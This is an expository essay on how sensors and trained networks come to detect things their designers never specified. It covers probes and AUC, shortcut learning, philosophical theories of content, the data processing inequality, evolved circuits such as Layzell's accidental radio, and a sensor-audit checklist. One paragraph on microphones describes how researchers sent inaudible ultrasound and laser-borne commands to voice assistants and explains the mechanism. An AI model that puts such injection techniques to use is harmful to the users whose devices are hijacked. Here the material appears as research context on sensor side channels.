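# Predicting and Trusting What Machines Perceive Beyond Their Design

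## What it means to detect something outside the design

Researchers have inferred patients' recorded race from the numbers inside neural networks trained to find disease in chest X-rays. That training used no race labels and did not require the networks to identify race.

An artificial perceptual system consists of a sensor and a program that turns the sensor's signal into an answer, such as a camera with software that reads number plates. Its designers decide what it should detect when they choose the hardware, label the training examples and write down the purpose. We call this the system's specified detection. Any sensitivity outside that specification is an unplanned detection, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Some unplanned detections are harmless, but others distort the answers or reveal facts that people would rather keep private, so anyone relying on the system would like to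 know about them beforehand. This is difficult, partly because the word "detects" covers several different claims.

### From the world to the answer

A simple invented example helps to separate them. A bakery hangs a camera over its conveyor belt and trains a neural network to sort photographs of loaves into burnt and not burnt. The bakery has two ovens, A and B, and the rack in oven B presses faint lines into the crust. The training labels do not record which oven baked each loaf.

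The camera is the sensor, the physical part that turns events in the world into the signal the system works on. Sensors usually record more than they are meant to. The bakery bought this one to record crust colour, but it also records the rack lines, the flour on the belt and perhaps the flicker of the lamps. Hardware can also do things its makers would expect far less. An evolutionary search shaped one circuit to oscillate, but it picked up radio waves instead, and the cybernetician Gordon Pask got an electrochemical device to respond to sound.

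The network then processes the signal through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. Training adjusts these computations until the final answers match the labels. The numbers computed before the answer are the network's representation of the input. Labels that distinguish only burnt from not burnt don't directly limit what other information those numbers carry. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", gives an example from earlier work on an image network trained only on object categories. The hypothesis was that a simple decoder could recover an object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output.

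A feature is a property of the input that some internal part of a trained system responds to, such as a dark patch or a set of parallel lines. Many researchers use the same word for the internal part itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points them to philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the activity inside the system) and its content (what that activity stands for). An engineer can locate the activity exactly and still be wrong about what it stands for.

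Even the output can go beyond the specification. The bakery's network gives each loaf a score between 0 and 1, and the score may be slightly higher for loaves from one oven without changing the verdict. A system that answers in free text has no fixed list of outputs, so a user can ask it where someone took a photograph even if no designer planned for the question.

### Present, encoded, used

Someone who claims that the bakery's network "detects" which oven baked a loaf may mean that the information is in the photograph (present), that it can be read from the network's representation (encoded), or that it changes the burnt score (used). Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a format some later process could exploit, and states that actually affect what the system does. Researchers in different fields use the word "representation"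 for different kinds of these states, which explains much of the misunderstanding between them.

Suppose the engineers shrink every photograph to a tiny thumbnail to save computing time. A patient person could sort the loaves by oven using the rack lines in the original photographs, but the thumbnails no longer show those lines. The camera's signal contains information about the oven that the network does not encode, and no later layer can recover it, because processing can at best preserve information.

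Now the engineers feed in the photographs at full size. To find out whether the network encodes the oven, they freeze it, collect its representations of a few thousand loaves, and train a small classifier to predict the oven from those numbers alone. Such a classifier is a probe. They then try it on loaves that it has not met before. Say there are five of these, with scores that run higher the more strongly the probe favours oven B:

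| Loaf | True oven | Probe's score for oven B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 |
| 3 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | A | 0.3 |
| 5 | A | 0.2 |

The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Two loaves came from oven B and three from oven A, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs to compare. Loaf 1 scores above all three loaves from oven A. Loaf 3 scores above loaves 4 and 5 but below loaf 2. The loaf from oven B therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

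The AUC depends only on the ranking of the loaves' scores. If the engineers call every loaf scoring above 0.5 an oven B loaf, they get three of the five right. Lowering the cutoff to 0.35 gets them four right but does not change the AUC. With only six pairs, one reversal changes the AUC by 0.17, so a real test needs many more loaves.

Suppose the AUC stays high on a larger test. The engineers then paint out the rack lines in a hundred photographs and run them through the network again, and the burnt scores do not change. The network encodes information about the oven but does not use it to produce the burnt scores, at least not through the rack lines.

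The bakery collected the training photographs for a third network during a month when oven B had a faulty thermostat, so most of the burnt loaves in the photographs carried rack lines. When the engineers paint out the lines, this network's burnt scores fall, so it is using them. The lines are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Once someone repairs the thermostat, good loaves from oven B will still get high burnt scores.

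*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, though existing definitions all describe it as easy to learn and successful on standard test sets. The paper adds that the definition must compare features, as its own test case does with an image's colour and the digit it shows. The rack lines are a shortcut only in comparison with the darkness of the crust, which would have served the bakery better. Shortcuts are hard to catch because the standard test set usually comes from the same place as the training data, so they give good results there too. External validation means testing on data from places or equipment not used in training. Testing at a second bakery with different racks would have exposed the problem quickly, unless its ovens had the same fault.

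A probe's success can mislead, and so can its failure. Whether a probe succeeds depends partly on how powerful it is. Baker and colleagues point out that signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that only a sufficiently complex decoder could read. Researchers therefore mostly use linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activations, and treat what these probes can read as a rough stand-in for what a later layer could easily pick up. If a linear probe fails, the network may still hold the information in another format and use it in that format.

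A successful probe does not show that the system uses the information the probe finds. Testing for use requires changing something and watching the output. Neuroscientists intervened on an area of the monkey brain whose activity goes with the direction of motion, and the monkey's judgements of direction changed. Painting out rack lines alters the stimulus instead. Baker and colleagues warn that unnatural stimuli can set off mechanisms that normal ones do not, and a smudge of retouched crust may well count as unnatural.

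### A coin machine and a frog

Even where the network uses the rack lines, it is responding to lines in a crust, and it is not obvious that this counts as detecting ovens. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, mostly using simpler devices as examples.

In the 1980s Daniel Dennett described a drinks machine, built in the United States, with a mechanism that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the mechanism into a certain physical state. A good enough slug does too, and everyone would call accepting it a mistake. If the machine is shipped to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. These have a different design from American quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the quarter-balboa is now the coin it is supposed to accept,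 and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

For Dennett, it matters how the machine got to Panama. If the local drinks franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, then accepting the first balboa already counts as a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, accepting the first balboa has no particular meaning until someone notices that the machine is useful. Opponents such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle largely accepted this account of vending machines, but they objected when he extended it to people, because they believed that human thoughts have meaning that doesn't come from any user or designer.

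It is harder to say what lies outside a frog's design, since nobody built the frog. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while moving objects around the inside of a grey hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. They found four main groups of fibres, which respond to standing contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. They found the convexity fibres the most remarkable. Such a fibre responds when a small dark object enters its field, and keeps responding if the object stops there. It does not respond to a straight edge or a change in the general lighting. It also did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object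 to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They knew that a frog will leap at any small moving object and will starve among motionless food, and their own stimuli included plain black disks. Philosophers later replaced the disk with a lead pellet and asked whether, when a frog swallows one, its eye has wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled something small, dark and moving.

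### Rival answers

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it. This leaves no room for error. If a pellet can cause the frog's signal, the signal stands for flies or pellets, and the frog was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which ties content to a state's causal role, likewise requires that a state be able to misrepresent.

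Many philosophers look for the missing standard of correctness in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which content depends on function, and function depends on what natural selection favoured a part for doing. Hearts pump and also thump, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. Fodor doubted that this settles much about frogs, arguing that selection cannot favour detecting flies over detecting small dark moving things where the two always occur together. The standard reply is that selection works through causes, and two properties that go together can still differ in what they cause. This answers the general worry well, but it doesn't settle what frogs detect, because both properties played a causal role in feeding ancestral frogs, which found flies by detecting small dark moving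 things.

So people who agree about history still disagree about content. Karen Neander ties the content to the property that triggers the response. She argues that the frog's visual pathway has never been sensitive to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured it for detecting nutrition, and the content is roughly "something small, dark and moving". On this view the frog is not mistaken about the pellet, but it can still make errors. A frog with damage to the thalamus, for example, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Ruth Millikan ties the content to the needs of the signal's consumer, the system that acts on it. Snapping helped frogs survive only when food was in front of them, so for her the content is "frog food" and the frog is mistaken about the pellet. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys that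 respond determines what a call is about.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to challenge Millikan's account of what brain states stand for. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red triggers. They enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to see more red, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account the state stands for the absence of predators, and she accepts that result. But Pietroski pointed out that the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted among the predators.

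*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes replacing intuitions about such cases with an empirical test. Dennett thought that when two readings of a function are equally well supported, no further fact decides between them. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* resists that conclusion, partly because it would also leave many states inside the human brain without definite content. Baker and colleagues, writing in 2026, still consider the content of the frog's signal an open question. Someone who only has to predict a system doesn't need to answer it. The first thing to find out is the trigger, because it carries over to new conditions, as the flag and the pellet both show. But a theory of the trigger won't settle which responses a hospital or a bakery should count as mistakes.

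### What "the network detects race" could mean

If the designers' intentions determine what a network detects, a network built to find disease in X-rays does not detect race, however well a probe can read race from it. Its sensitivity to race is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. But training can also give a network functions its designers did not plan. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which is about language models, treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training error. If disease was more common in one racial group in the training hospital, and features that go with race reduced the error for that reason, then training selected the weights partly for responding to those features, even though no engineer wanted this. If the features merely accompanied others that reduced the error,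 training did not select for that response. A probe may give similar results in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about the training data and about what the output depends on.

Fred Dretske thought that a machine could acquire functions of its own by learning. Fodor objected that no clear moment separates an animal's learning from its later use of what it has learned. Many neural networks do have such a moment, when engineers stop training and freeze the weights, so the objection has less force for them.

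On the view that a network's response represents whatever triggers it, "detects race" is at best shorthand. Race is a category in the patient's record, while the sensor receives radiation that has passed through the patient's body. The network responds to some property of the image that correlates with recorded race in the hospitals that supplied the data. That property might be anatomical or come from the equipment. Until someone identifies it, "detects race" describes only a correlation, and nobody can be confident that the correlation will hold in another hospital.

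On the consumer's view, the result depends on whether the network uses the race-linked features to score disease. If it doesn't, only the probe added by the researcher uses the information. A company that attached the probe and sold the system as a race classifier would give the same internal states a new job and a new set of errors, as the drinks franchise did in Panama. If the disease scores do depend on those features, the rest of the network uses them as a sign of disease. On Millikan's reading, the state would then stand for disease, much as the kimu's red stands for a hill without predators, and it would be wrong about every healthy patient who set it off.

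## Establishing what the sensor responds to

No later layer could recover the rack lines from the bakery's thumbnails, and the same is true of anything a sensor fails to record. The sensor is a good place to start an audit because it sets an upper limit on what the rest of the system can detect, and that limit is often higher than the designers think.

### The upper limit

Information theory has an exact statement of this limit, called the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, such as which of the bakery's two ovens baked a loaf. Let S be the sensor's signal and R anything a program computes from that signal. If R depends on W only through S, then

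I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about the world.

Suppose each oven bakes half the loaves, so the engineers start with one bit of uncertainty about any loaf. The camera reports either lines or no lines, and its reading is wrong about the oven one time in ten. With an error rate p, such a reading carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, or about 0.53 here. Then a faulty cable flips one reading in ten at random. The reading that arrives is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, because two errors cancel out, and it carries about 0.32 bits. No program that receives the reading can restore it to 0.53 bits. Even with a perfect cable, no program could name the oven correctly more than nine times in ten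 from one such reading.

The proof is short. One can split the information that S and R jointly give about W in two ways:

I(W; S) + I(W; R | S) = I(W; R) + I(W; S | R)

The bar means "for someone who already has". R adds no information about W for someone who already has S, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

The condition that R depends on W only through S is easy to break without noticing. If the bakery runs oven A in the morning and oven B in the afternoon, the image file's time stamp reveals which oven was used even when the picture doesn't. Training can also seem to break the condition. A program that sharpens blurred portraits will draw in eyelashes, but it bases them on the faces in its training data, so the eyelashes are not evidence about the person in the picture. The inequality limits only the amount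 of information, so a network's layers can still make that information easier for a probe to read.

### Combining inputs and acquiring new ones

The auditory physiologist Peter Cariani (1998) made the same point without the mathematics. If the features a designer gives a trainable classifier lack the information needed for a task, no computation on those features can supply it. Somebody has to notice the gap and add a new feature.

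Cariani therefore separates two ways in which a machine can improve. It can combine its existing inputs in new ways, or it can acquire a new kind of input, which he calls a new primitive. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues compare primitives to the letters of an alphabet. Ordinary learning makes new words from fixed letters, while a machine that builds itself a new sensor adds a letter. One of their examples of making new words is a small research robot with no weight sensor, which learned from size alone to tell objects its gripper could lift from objects that were too heavy. Size was a good enough guide among the objects it met, but the robot would presumably have misclassified a large block of polystyrene as too heavy.

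A device that can change its own sensors no longer depends entirely on its designer for the kinds of information it gets. Cariani calls this a degree of "epistemic autonomy", and he describes four ways to reach it:

- **Prosthesis** puts something between the world and an existing sensor. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot sense, into clicks, which they can.
- **Active measurement** uses movement to change what a sensor picks up. A child who pokes an object learns things that looking at it would not reveal.
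- **Building a new sensor** adds hardware that did not exist before. The immune system does this when it produces many different antibodies and makes more of those that bind to an invader.
- **Internal sensing** brings a rich copy of the outside world into the device, where new detectors can form as they become useful. The fluid of the inner ear carries the motion of a sound in this way, and hair cells respond to parts of it.

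The first three can raise the upper limit, because each changes the signal that enters the system. Internal sensing does not, because it draws on information that the internal medium already carried. This makes Cariani's line between new words and new letters less sharp than it first looks. A neural network trained on raw pixels starts with millions of letters, and a combination of them that no designer thought of can look from outside exactly like a new sense.

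### An ear made of iron threads

When Cariani was writing, he knew of only one kind of artefact that had built its own sensors, the electrochemical devices Gordon Pask made in the late 1950s. Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Iron came out of the solution where the current was strongest and formed threads between the electrodes. These threads had a lower resistance than the liquid, so they drew more current, while threads that carried no current dissolved again. The threads competed for the limited current, and over time a stable network grew.

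Pask trained the network by supplying extra current when it responded as he wanted. The extra current let the threads grow more but did not specify what they should grow into. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affected how the threads formed. If a structure responded to one of these in a way that brought it more current, it tended to survive.

In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo retell the story of the first "ear" as remembered by Stafford Beer, Pask's friend and fellow cybernetician. One night in 1956 or 1957, he and Pask cut sections out of the threads and watched them grow back. They wanted a harder test, so Pask proposed that the cell should survive only if it responded to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window over Baker Street to catch the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the cell, announced that it was growing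 an ear. In experiments Pask reported in 1958, a network first responded to a 50 Hz tone and then, with more training, distinguished it from a 100 Hz tone. According to Bird and colleagues, this took about half a day. Pask grew other networks that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

The evidence for this story is limited. Beer wrote down his memories more than forty years later and could not recall exactly how they had rewarded the cell. The microphone is also a problem because it is itself a sensor. If its signal reached the cell as an electric current rather than a vibration, Pask and Beer had supplied the new channel themselves. Pask's magnetic and chemical detectors support the general claim better, since magnetic fields and chemicals act on the threads directly.

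### A chip that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Adrian Thompson ran an evolutionary search on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Using a corner of 10 × 10 cells, he sought a circuit that would output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component for this. Thompson provided neither, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones.

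The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. Strings with higher scores left more offspring, with a few random changes. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant five volts whichever tone was played. By generation 220 the best one more or less copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the output was clean. The run took two to three weeks.

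Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values, one after another, and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed them. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had designed its cells to behave as digital logic gates that communicate through wires, but the search could use any physical behaviour of the transistors in those gates.

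The circuit also responded to temperature. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At 43 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone did. Although the circuit was not meant to measure temperature, its average output voltage would indicate the chip's temperature at an input of about 3 kHz, where the output alternates between high and low.

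Thompson also moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. The two regions were nominally identical, so the difference would not have appeared on a specification sheet.

### The accidental radio

Thompson fed the tone to his circuit through a wire, but in a later experiment by Paul Layzell, the signal came in by a route that nobody had provided. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that produces its own steady rhythm) without using capacitors. He used ten transistors on a board whose programmable switches could connect the parts in almost any arrangement.

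Random arrangements of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to select. He therefore changed the fitness function (the formula that scores each circuit) to reward a strong output of any kind, even noise, and to give a higher score for a steady frequency close to the 25 kHz target. Half of his 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of that target.

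Some other circuits also scored well without oscillating. On an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about, apparently because they were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The formula rewarded amplifiers, and the equipment took its 20 samples in two thousandths of a second, during which the radio signal was steady enough to count as success.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks printed on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which has enormous electrical resistance and so draws almost no current. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate had another unplanned sensitivity. When someone brought a hand close, the output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched earth.

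Layzell's other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways that would be easy to miss. Some in earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current leaked through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. When Layzell reloaded the circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the original order. A test that began with a restart would therefore have missed the iron's influence.

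### Could a simulation have found the radio?

Bird and Layzell name three conditions for evolving a device into a new sensor. The device must be in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed jobs, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They conclude that evolving a new sensor in simulation is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor and includes only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, so evolution can only choose from what the programmer included.

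Their own experiments partly support this. Layzell simulated his oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected the real circuits to have, and the simulations did not oscillate. An earlier circuit did work in simulation when he added the oscilloscope as a simple resistance, but by then he already knew about the oscilloscope's role.

*Metasensor* (Braccini, 2025) proposes an extra layer that sits between the environment and a robot's existing sensors and evolves its own interpretation of what it receives. In the simulated demonstration, the robot steers away from light but cannot detect the red areas on the floor. Braccini added four floor sensors and a small neural network, which shines light on the robot's own sensors to turn it away from the red. Over 30 runs of evolution, the robot with the best networks spent a median of 53.5 steps out of 1,000 on the red areas, which covered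 about a third of the floor. Braccini calls this sensor evolution, but he added the floor sensors himself, so in Cariani's terms evolution found a new word and not a new letter. He also suggests using sensors that cover a very wide range of frequencies on real robots, where evolution could come across signals that nobody had listed.

The claim is still too strong in principle. Programmers write the rules of a simulation but do not foresee everything that follows from them. If a rounding error made a simulated lamp flicker whenever an obstacle was near, an evolved robot could come to rely on the flicker. It would then be detecting obstacles in a way nobody planned, entirely inside a computer, though this would not help it in a real room. Bird and colleagues themselves call it an open and controversial question whether pure computation can produce new primitives. Also, two devices that both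 meet all three conditions cannot show that each condition is necessary. An auditor can use a simulation to check a suspected channel, but the absence of an unsuspected channel in the simulation is very weak evidence that the real device has none.

### Ordinary cameras and microphones

Bird and Layzell's conditions concern building a new sensor, but an ordinary sensor with a fixed function can respond to unexpected things without any evolution.

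An ordinary video of a face can reveal the person's pulse. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The change in a single pixel may be smaller than one step of brightness, but software can detect it by averaging over the whole face. If each pixel has random noise of two brightness steps, and the noise in different pixels is independent, the average of 10,000 pixels has noise of 2/√10,000 = 0.02 steps. A rise and fall of 0.1 steps then stands out clearly, so the precision of a single pixel understates what the camera can detect. The inequality still holds, because S is the entire video and not a single pixel.

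Sound can leave traces in a silent video by making light objects, such as a crisp packet or a leaf, vibrate by a tiny fraction of a pixel. Researchers have recovered speech and music from these movements, most clearly with high-speed cameras. A camera that takes 60 frames a second can also capture vibrations faster than its frame rate if it reads its image row by row, as many cameras do, because each row records a slightly different moment. A thousand rows per frame give up to 60,000 readings a second, with gaps.

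Microphones can respond to sounds that people can't hear. A microphone's output is mostly proportional to the pressure on it, but a small part is proportional to the square of that pressure. Squaring a mixture of two tones produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Ultrasound at 40 and 41 kHz therefore produces a 1 kHz signal inside the device, and this signal passes through the filter meant to remove ultrasound. Researchers have used this effect to give voice assistants inaudible commands. They have also sent silent commands from a distance by varying a laser's brightness to follow the sound of a voice. This works because light that falls on a small microphone can heat its parts and disturb its electronics.

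### A sensor audit

1. Trace the whole path from the world to the first numbers that the software receives. Include the housing, the cables, the power supply and any instrument attached for testing.
2. For each part on that path, list everything physical that could affect it, such as heat, light, vibration, and electric and magnetic fields. Try stimuli outside the range on the specification sheet as well as inside it.
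3. Before ruling anything out as too faint or too fast, work out what the sensor records over all its pixels, rows and frames together.
4. Look for routes around the sensor, such as time stamps, file names, compression settings and equipment labels.
5. Record the raw signal with the intended stimulus missing, for instance with the lens covered or the room quiet. If the signal still varies, find out what it varies with.
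6. Change one condition at a time. Warm the device, move it, switch off the equipment around it and try a second unit of the same model. Do this while it is running and again after a restart, since the soldering iron mattered only in the first case.
7. If an automatic search chose the hardware or its settings, read the scoring formula and ask what else would earn a high score. Then watch the output for much longer than the scoring did.
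8. If some kind of information must not get through, remove it at the sensor, with an optical filter or a coarser resolution. Once it is gone and no other route carries it, the data processing inequality guarantees that no later program can bring it back. Finding no trace of it in a signal that may still contain it gives no such guarantee.

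## Predicting what training will teach a system to detect

A trained network uses only some of what its sensor records. Anyone who could predict which part would know where to look for unplanned detections before running any tests. Making that prediction requires some understanding of how training works.

Each layer of a network computes a set of numbers, called units. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. The training program calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times.

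This procedure doesn't specify what the middle layers should respond to. If a unit in the bakery's network happens to respond slightly to rack lines, and this helps separate burnt loaves from good ones, training strengthens the response, whether or not anyone has a name for what it detects.

### Beds, lamps and dogs

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network that sorted photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, bookshops and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training photographs were labelled with the kind of place but not the objects in it.

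They first removed objects one at a time from photographs in which people had outlined every object. At each step they removed the object the correct answer depended on least, stopping when the network got the place wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the last things left in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookshops, a bookcase remained in 96%.

Next, for each unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked paid online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark any that didn't fit. In the last layer that still preserved where things were in the picture, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. A network of the same design, trained on photographs of single objects that included many animals, had fifteen units that detected dogs.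 Because the method uses only a unit's 60 strongest responses, it doesn't show what else activates the unit moderately.

To explain why units detected these objects and not others, Zhou and colleagues counted how often each object occurred in a set of annotated scenes and how often it was the best single clue to the type of place. The most useful result for prediction is that the number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was as a clue (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Walls, for example, are in almost every indoor photograph but do little to distinguish a kitchen from an office. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether changing the place labels would change the detectors, although the dog units suggest that it would.

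### A sentiment unit in a text predictor

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews solely to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually a letter. They then used the network's 4,096 units to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and noticed that the sorting depended almost entirely on one unit. A simple cutoff on that unit sorted 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096.

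The network also used this unit. It wrote new reviews that were favourable when Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive extreme, and complaints when they held it at its negative extreme. The complaints sometimes included praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

Encoding whether the reviewer is pleased helps a network predict the next letter, because "I would" continues differently in each case. It is therefore unsurprising that the network learned to represent sentiment. This doesn't explain why the information ended up in a single unit when it could have been spread over hundreds, and Radford and colleagues call this an open question.

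The training text also limited what the network learned. On reviews of local businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000 times larger. One reason Radford and colleagues suggest is that these reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which seldom come up in product reviews.

### Number units, and a control that changed the story

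Training may not account for every detector found in a trained network. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units tuned to number. Each responded most to a particular number of items in the picture, much as certain neurons do in animals. According to the website Geometry Matters, almost 10% of the units were tuned this way. In the University of Tübingen's announcement, *number sense arises from the recognition of visible objects*, Nieder suggests that the finding could explain why newborns and untrained animals have a sense of number.

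Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) then tried the same kind of test without the training. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they took a trained image network, randomly shuffled the weights within each of its filtering layers, and showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some units were still tuned to number. KAIST, the group's university in South Korea, describes the result as evidence that such abilities can arise from the structure of layered circuits without learning. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of weight values that training produced, but *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that number-selective units also appear in networks with random starting weights.

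The same paper describes how this can happen. Some units become more active as dots are added, others become less active, and a later unit can add their outputs. Suppose that for one to five dots, one unit outputs 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and another outputs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The sum is 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, which peaks at three dots. In a large network with random weights, some units will receive a suitable mixture by chance.

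A network therefore doesn't need training on objects to develop number units, at least when the images show dots. Training may still matter for ordinary photographs, where a network has to separate objects from their background before it can tell how many there are. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) found that trained and untrained versions of one network coded number differently in real scenes, and attributed the difference to experience with pictures.

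Anyone claiming that training taught a network to detect something should run the same test on a copy with random weights. If the copy also passes, the detector may come from the network's design rather than training.

### A rule and a worked example

These cases suggest that a system tends to learn a feature when the feature is in the input, predicts the target and is easy to extract. The last two conditions can conflict, and even the simplest model is enough to show what happens when they do.

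Let each label y be +1 or −1, equally often. Feature A always has the same sign as the label, but its size is only 0.1. Feature B has size 1, but its sign is right only 80% of the time. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

output = w_A · A + w_B · B

Both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, averaged over all examples. At the first step, each weight moves in proportion to the average of the label times the feature:

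- for A, the average is 0.1
- for B, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

B's weight therefore grows 6 times as much as A's. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the output, and B's value is also 10 times larger, so B's contribution grows 60 times as much. Early in training, the output depends much more on B, the less reliable feature, because B is easier to use.

The result depends on how long training lasts. If each step moves the weights by a tenth of these averages, B's weight climbs to about 0.58 in the first 50 steps. A's weight rises slowly throughout, because A corrects the errors B leaves. Until about step 735, B still outweighs A whenever they disagree, and the model is right 80% of the time. After that, A outweighs B and the model is right every time. With enough further training, B's weight shrinks back towards zero.

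If B is right in every training example, it leaves no errors for A to correct, so A's and B's contributions stay in the ratio 1 to 100 however long training lasts. The finished model takes 99% of its output from B and will be wrong once B stops matching the label. The bakery's third network learned rack lines in much this way, and networks trained on hospital images can pick up the marks of a particular hospital.

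### Predictivity and availability

Researchers use "predictivity" for how reliable a feature is and "availability" for how easy it is to extract. In experiments that varied the two separately in artificial data, linear models like the one above ended up fairly unbiased, which is consistent with the recovery after step 735. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make networks rely too heavily on the more available feature.

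Availability usually depends on more than size, which makes it harder to measure. A network can fail to learn a feature even when it is perfectly reliable and plainly visible in the input. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small networks to produce a new row of bits from a row of random bits. Each new bit depended on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits were 1, and the networks had to discover which bits mattered. They could learn any version of the task with rows of 8 bits, but with rows of 32 they learned almost none in 10,000 steps, except when each new bit depended on a single input bit or on all of them.

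The worked example helps explain this. If an answer depends on three bits, each bit alone matches it exactly half the time. The average of label times feature is zero for each bit, so a linear model's first step would not favour the right bits over the others. When Baherwani and colleagues gave networks a built-in preference for the right positions in rows of 16, the networks learned almost at once.

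Availability also depends on the network's design. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through a fixed set of learned weights, learned this task about ten times faster than a transformer, the standard design for language models. But it did worse than the transformer on a second task, which required finding the same local pattern at every position.

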